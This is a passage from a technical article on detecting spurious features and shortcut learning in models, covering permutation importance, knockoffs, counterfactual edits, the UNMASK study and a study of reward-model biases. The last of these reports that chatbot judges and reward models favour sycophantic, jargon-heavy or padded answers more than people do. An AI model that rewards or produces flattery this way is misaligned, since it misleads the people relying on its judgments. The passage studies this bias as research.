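Bladen and colleagues present their formula for c as a conjecture that fits their simulations. It can be proved, because c is simply the weight that each remaining feature gets in a regression that predicts the removed one. The same reasoning works for any pattern of correlations and gives a rise of

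wⱼ²Vⱼ(1 − Rⱼ²),

where Rⱼ² again measures how well the other features predict feature j. For a feature with a per-SD weight of 1:

| Rⱼ² | Rise in loss after permuting | Rise in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.01 |

These results assume the model has estimated the weights exactly. In simulations with random forests, which combine many decision trees, both measures followed roughly the same trends, with some systematic deviations. Bladen and colleagues also show that the retraining measure is proportional to a weight's t-statistic, which is the weight divided by its standard error. An ordinary significance test can therefore miss a feature with near-copies for the same reason retraining does.

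In the bird photograph example, permuting the background cuts the model's accuracy from 90% to 50%, but retraining without the background gives 86%, because the retrained model uses the caption instead. Permutation measures how much the existing model relies on the background, while retraining measures whether the background contains information that the other features lack. Someone who cleared the background because accuracy fell only four points after retraining would be keeping a model whose predictions always follow the background.

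Permutation can understate a feature's importance when the feature has copies. If two identical features share a weight equally, shuffling one raises the loss by only a quarter as much as shuffling both in the same order. Near-copies should therefore be shuffled together.

A more common objection is that shuffling creates impossible examples. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Such examples don't distort the result for a linear model, because each feature has the same effect everywhere, but a neural network's output for a retired child may be arbitrary.

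One remedy is to predict each feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. Converting every feature to a normal distribution first keeps the new values within the observed range. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new examples follow the same distribution as the originals.

However, shuffling only the errors changes what the test measures. In a linear regression, it raises the loss by 2wⱼ²Vⱼ(1 − Rⱼ²), twice the rise after retraining. Borgonovo and colleagues say this version measures a feature's unique information, so it could also make a shortcut with near-copies look harmless.

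### Knockoffs

A list of large weights doesn't show how many of them are due to chance. Knockoffs estimate this by comparing each feature with a synthetic copy. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced the method for linear regression. A common version has four steps:

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, without looking at the labels.
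2. Fit one model to the originals and knockoffs together, usually with an L1 penalty.
3. Give each feature the score Wⱼ = |its weight| − |its knockoff's weight|.
4. Keep the features with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive cut-off for which

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t)/(number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

*A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference* (2016) explains that if a feature has no association with the label once the others are fixed, its weight and its knockoff's weight have identical distributions. Its score is then as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of very negative scores estimates how many of the very positive ones are false. If 40 features score at least t and three score −t or less, the estimated false share of the 40 is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The method keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false features among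 those it selects, at or below q.

In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) extended the method to any relation between features and label. This includes logistic regression, for which they found that the usual p-values can be far from valid. The extension requires the user to know how the features are distributed, although preliminary experiments suggested that an estimate may be good enough. In genetic data on Crohn's disease, their method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

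The method tests conditional association, so a discovery is false only if the feature adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. The photo caption would be a false discovery, although it matches the label 86% of the time. The water in the background would be a true discovery, and so would a suppressor. Because shortcuts can be true discoveries, a list with a false discovery rate of 10% could consist entirely of shortcuts.

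A feature's absence from the list doesn't clear it either. If two features are nearly identical, their knockoffs must closely resemble them, so their scores are close to zero and the method may miss both. *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024) recommends testing strongly correlated features as a group.

### Comparing weights across settings

Comparing weights across settings comes closer to testing spuriousness than any other test that uses only data. In the coloured digits, only the spurious feature's weight changed between the two settings. But a genuine feature's weight can change too, even if its effect on every individual is the same.

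*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes this problem in medical trials. A treatment that changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount can get a smaller weight in a study that mixes smokers and non-smokers than in a study of non-smokers alone, because leaving smoking out of the model shrinks the treatment's weight.

Chance differences are another problem, since each of the two weights has its own error. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, avoid fitting two separate models. They keep the old model and learn only a correction for the new setting:

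new log-odds = old model's log-odds + δ₁x₁ + … + δₖxₖ.

An L1 penalty on the δ's sets most of them to zero, and the nonzero ones point to the features whose relation to the label has changed.

Tests on three healthcare datasets used simulated labels so that the features that had changed were known. When few features had changed, a version of the method with knockoffs identified them with average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.99. Comparing the predictions of two separately fitted models gave average AUCs of 0.64 to 0.83.

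Lyu and colleagues then compared real data on COVID-19 hospitalisations from before and after the Omicron variant. The feature that changed most was respiratory failure, which became less strongly associated with hospitalisation. They attribute this partly to Omicron being worse at infecting lung cells. Respiratory failure is a genuine feature, and its weight changed because the disease changed. The test identifies which features' weights changed, but somebody still has to find out why.

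### Counter-evidence and edits

A more direct test of reliance looks at examples in which the cue contradicts the label, such as landbirds photographed over water. If the model relies on water, it should answer "waterbird" more often for these than for other landbirds. With rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ examples, and p as the rate for both groups combined, a two-proportion test calculates

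z = (p₁ − p₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Values above about 2.3 would occur less than 1% of the time by chance.

This test can flag a feature that the model doesn't use. The model of the bird photographs gives the caption no weight, yet it classifies 68% of landbirds whose captions wrongly mention water as waterbirds, compared with 0.6% of other landbirds, because the backgrounds of those photographs often contain water too. The test can also miss a feature that the model does use. It would miss shape in the model with only shape and background, because a misleading shape never changes that model's answers.

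Editing solves both problems if the edit changes only the suspected feature. Rewriting the caption would leave the model's output unchanged, and altering the bird's shape would shift the log-odds. If an edit shifts the output but people agree that the correct label is the same, that is some evidence that the feature is spurious. Wang and Culotta had to approximate such edits by matching similar sentences. Language models can now write them, but they may change more than the suspected feature.

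### UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines several of these tests into an automatic procedure for text classifiers. The August 2026 preprint applies the procedure to BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more extensive training). The main datasets are MultiNLI and CivilComments, which contains about 269,000 training comments labelled as toxic or not.

GPT-4o is first shown batches of training texts without their labels and asked for superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". Two language models then check and repair the code, and the procedure merges duplicates.

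Next, a significance test on 70% of a 5,000-text sample checks whether each pattern is associated with each label, with a correction for the number of tests. The odds ratio, which is exp(weight) for a yes-or-no feature on its own, must also be at least 1.5. Patterns that pass must pass again on the remaining 30% of the sample. The procedure then keeps the ten with the best combined score for odds ratio, frequency and precision.

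The two-proportion test comes next, using examples that contain the pattern but don't have its associated label. Finally, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. A pattern counts as confirmed if the average probability of its associated label falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

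| Patterns remaining | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 625 | 1,695 |
| After merging similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| After checking the code | 301 | 418 |
| After merging patterns that match the same texts | 172 | 223 |
| Ten best after statistical validation | 10 | 10 |
| Passed the two-proportion test | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits, BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits, RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

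The two-proportion test removed none of the flagged features, while the edits showed that BERT relied on three patterns that RoBERTa did not. A linear-model weight fitted to the training data would have been the same for both models, so it could not have shown this difference.

The only pattern that failed for both models had the highest odds ratio, 10.0. It requires a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. Its reported frequency and precision imply that it matched only about six of the 1,500 held-out examples. The edits produced only 27 usable pairs, and the average fall in probability was 7.4 points, nearly the same as for negation words (7.9 points), which passed with 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava take the result as consistent with the models not using the pattern, but the test was too small to settle whether the models use it, since a 95% interval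 for BERT would run from a fall of roughly 17 points to a rise of 2.

Some edits may also change the correct label. A human auditor judged that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved it. On MultiNLI the count was 45 of 50, and the other five were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten weakens a contradiction, and the model correctly lowers the probability of contradiction by 50 points each time, the average falls by five points even if the model uses no shortcut. Edits of a similar size that leave the pattern in place would be a useful control. When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so part of the fall may be due to another pattern.

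An edit can confirm that a model relies on a feature without showing that the feature is spurious. The largest effect on CivilComments came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which cut the probability of toxicity that BERT assigned by 67 points, but most people would call an insult a genuine sign of toxicity. On two sets of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 sentiment patterns that had enough examples to test. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the model had learned to ignore these words as surface cues. But an edit that preserves the sentiment has to express it in another way, so the model may just detect praise however it is worded.

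In their last stage, they sort the training examples by label and by whether a confirmed pattern is present, draw equal numbers from each group, and retrain the final layer. On CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, above the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

On MultiNLI, retraining the final layer didn't help. Training BERT alongside a simple model that sees only the suspected patterns raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set built to mislead models that rely on words shared between the sentences.

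A comparison of UNMASK with a simpler word list is relevant to weight screens. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by their association with toxicity, the top ten were all insults, whereas UNMASK's patterns included terms for six of the eight religious, racial and other identities that the dataset tracks. Reweighting with the word list gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, or 68.2% if the words first went through the same statistical validation as UNMASK's patterns. With another reweighting method, however, the word list did better than UNMASK.

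### Flattery, fluff and fog

UNMASK removes features from existing texts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead added features to chatbots' answers to test their effect on preference models. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Three people chose between the two rewritten versions, and the majority decided. Comparing the rewrites with each other, rather than with the original answer, meant that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

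On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Both people and models strongly preferred lists, with no similar gap between them. The reward models liked sycophancy slightly less than people did, but three chatbots acting as judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

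Some of the disagreement comes from the human votes. The reported agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a split vote as two thirds. For length it was 71.9%, so only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote, and other voters could easily have produced a different majority on the rest.

The questions about length came from Chatbot Arena, where longer answers tend to win. People usually disliked answers that were longer without saying more, which supports LMSYS's suspicion that length in the Arena is partly a proxy for quality.

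To trace the source of the models' preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that the models amplify small imbalances in the training data.

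The imbalances explain only part of the gap between the models' preferences and people's. Lists had a much larger imbalance than jargon, yet the models preferred lists as often as people did, and preferred jargon more than twice as often as people did. Five features are too few to estimate how much of the gap the imbalances explain. Training new models on balanced data would be a better test.

The researchers instead fine-tuned the existing models on 500 to 1,000 extra pairs per feature, most of which had the unwanted feature added to a rejected answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, while the changes for the other three features could be due to chance. This shows that new data can correct such preferences, but it doesn't show that imbalances in the old data caused them.

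### An order of checks for one feature

Suppose a logistic regression fitted to MultiNLI gives a large weight to negation words in the second sentence, and we want to know whether BERT uses them as a shortcut for "contradicts". It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

| Check | Would clear the feature | Would confirm the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Per-SD weight, with near-copies added together | Close to zero | Among the largest |
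| Refitting on new samples | Sign or size varies widely | Sign and size hold |
| Permuting it in the linear model, with near-copies | Output hardly changes | Output changes considerably |
| Comparing settings that break the suspected shortcut | Weight stays the same | Weight shrinks or reverses |
| Counter-evidence cases in BERT | Same error rate with and without negation | More wrong answers of "contradicts" |
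| Edits that preserve the correct label | Narrow interval around zero | Probability of "contradicts" falls |

The first three checks can clear only the logistic regression, because BERT might use negation in ways that a linear model can't.

Going by UNMASK's figures, about 20% of sentence pairs contain the negation pattern, so its standard deviation is 0.40. The pattern's odds ratio of 2.86 corresponds to a weight of 1.05 in a model with no other features, or 0.42 per standard deviation. The "always" and "never" pattern has a larger weight, 2.30, but only 0.15 per standard deviation, so negation deserves attention first.

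With 1,500 held-out examples, the standard error of the weight on negation is about 0.13, so the weight is unlikely to be due to chance. Permuting the negation feature would then show how much the linear model relies on it. If retraining without the feature barely reduces performance, other features probably contain the same information, and the later checks should cover them together.

Comparing weights across settings is hard with MultiNLI. The dataset includes several kinds of text, but people wrote all the second sentences under similar instructions, so a habit of using "not" to write contradictions would affect every kind of text. A stable weight would clear negation only if it also held in data collected differently.

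By the two-proportion test, both models were more likely to answer "contradicts" wrongly when negation was present. Something that accompanies negation could still be the cause. The edits address this more directly. BERT's fall of 7.9 points has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. To confirm the shortcut, the fall should also be clearly larger than the fall after edits that reword the sentence but keep the negation.

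Even then, the problem would be that BERT responds more to the word than to its meaning. Deleting negation words would be the wrong fix because the task depends on them. Reweighting the examples keeps the words but makes them less predictive of the label.
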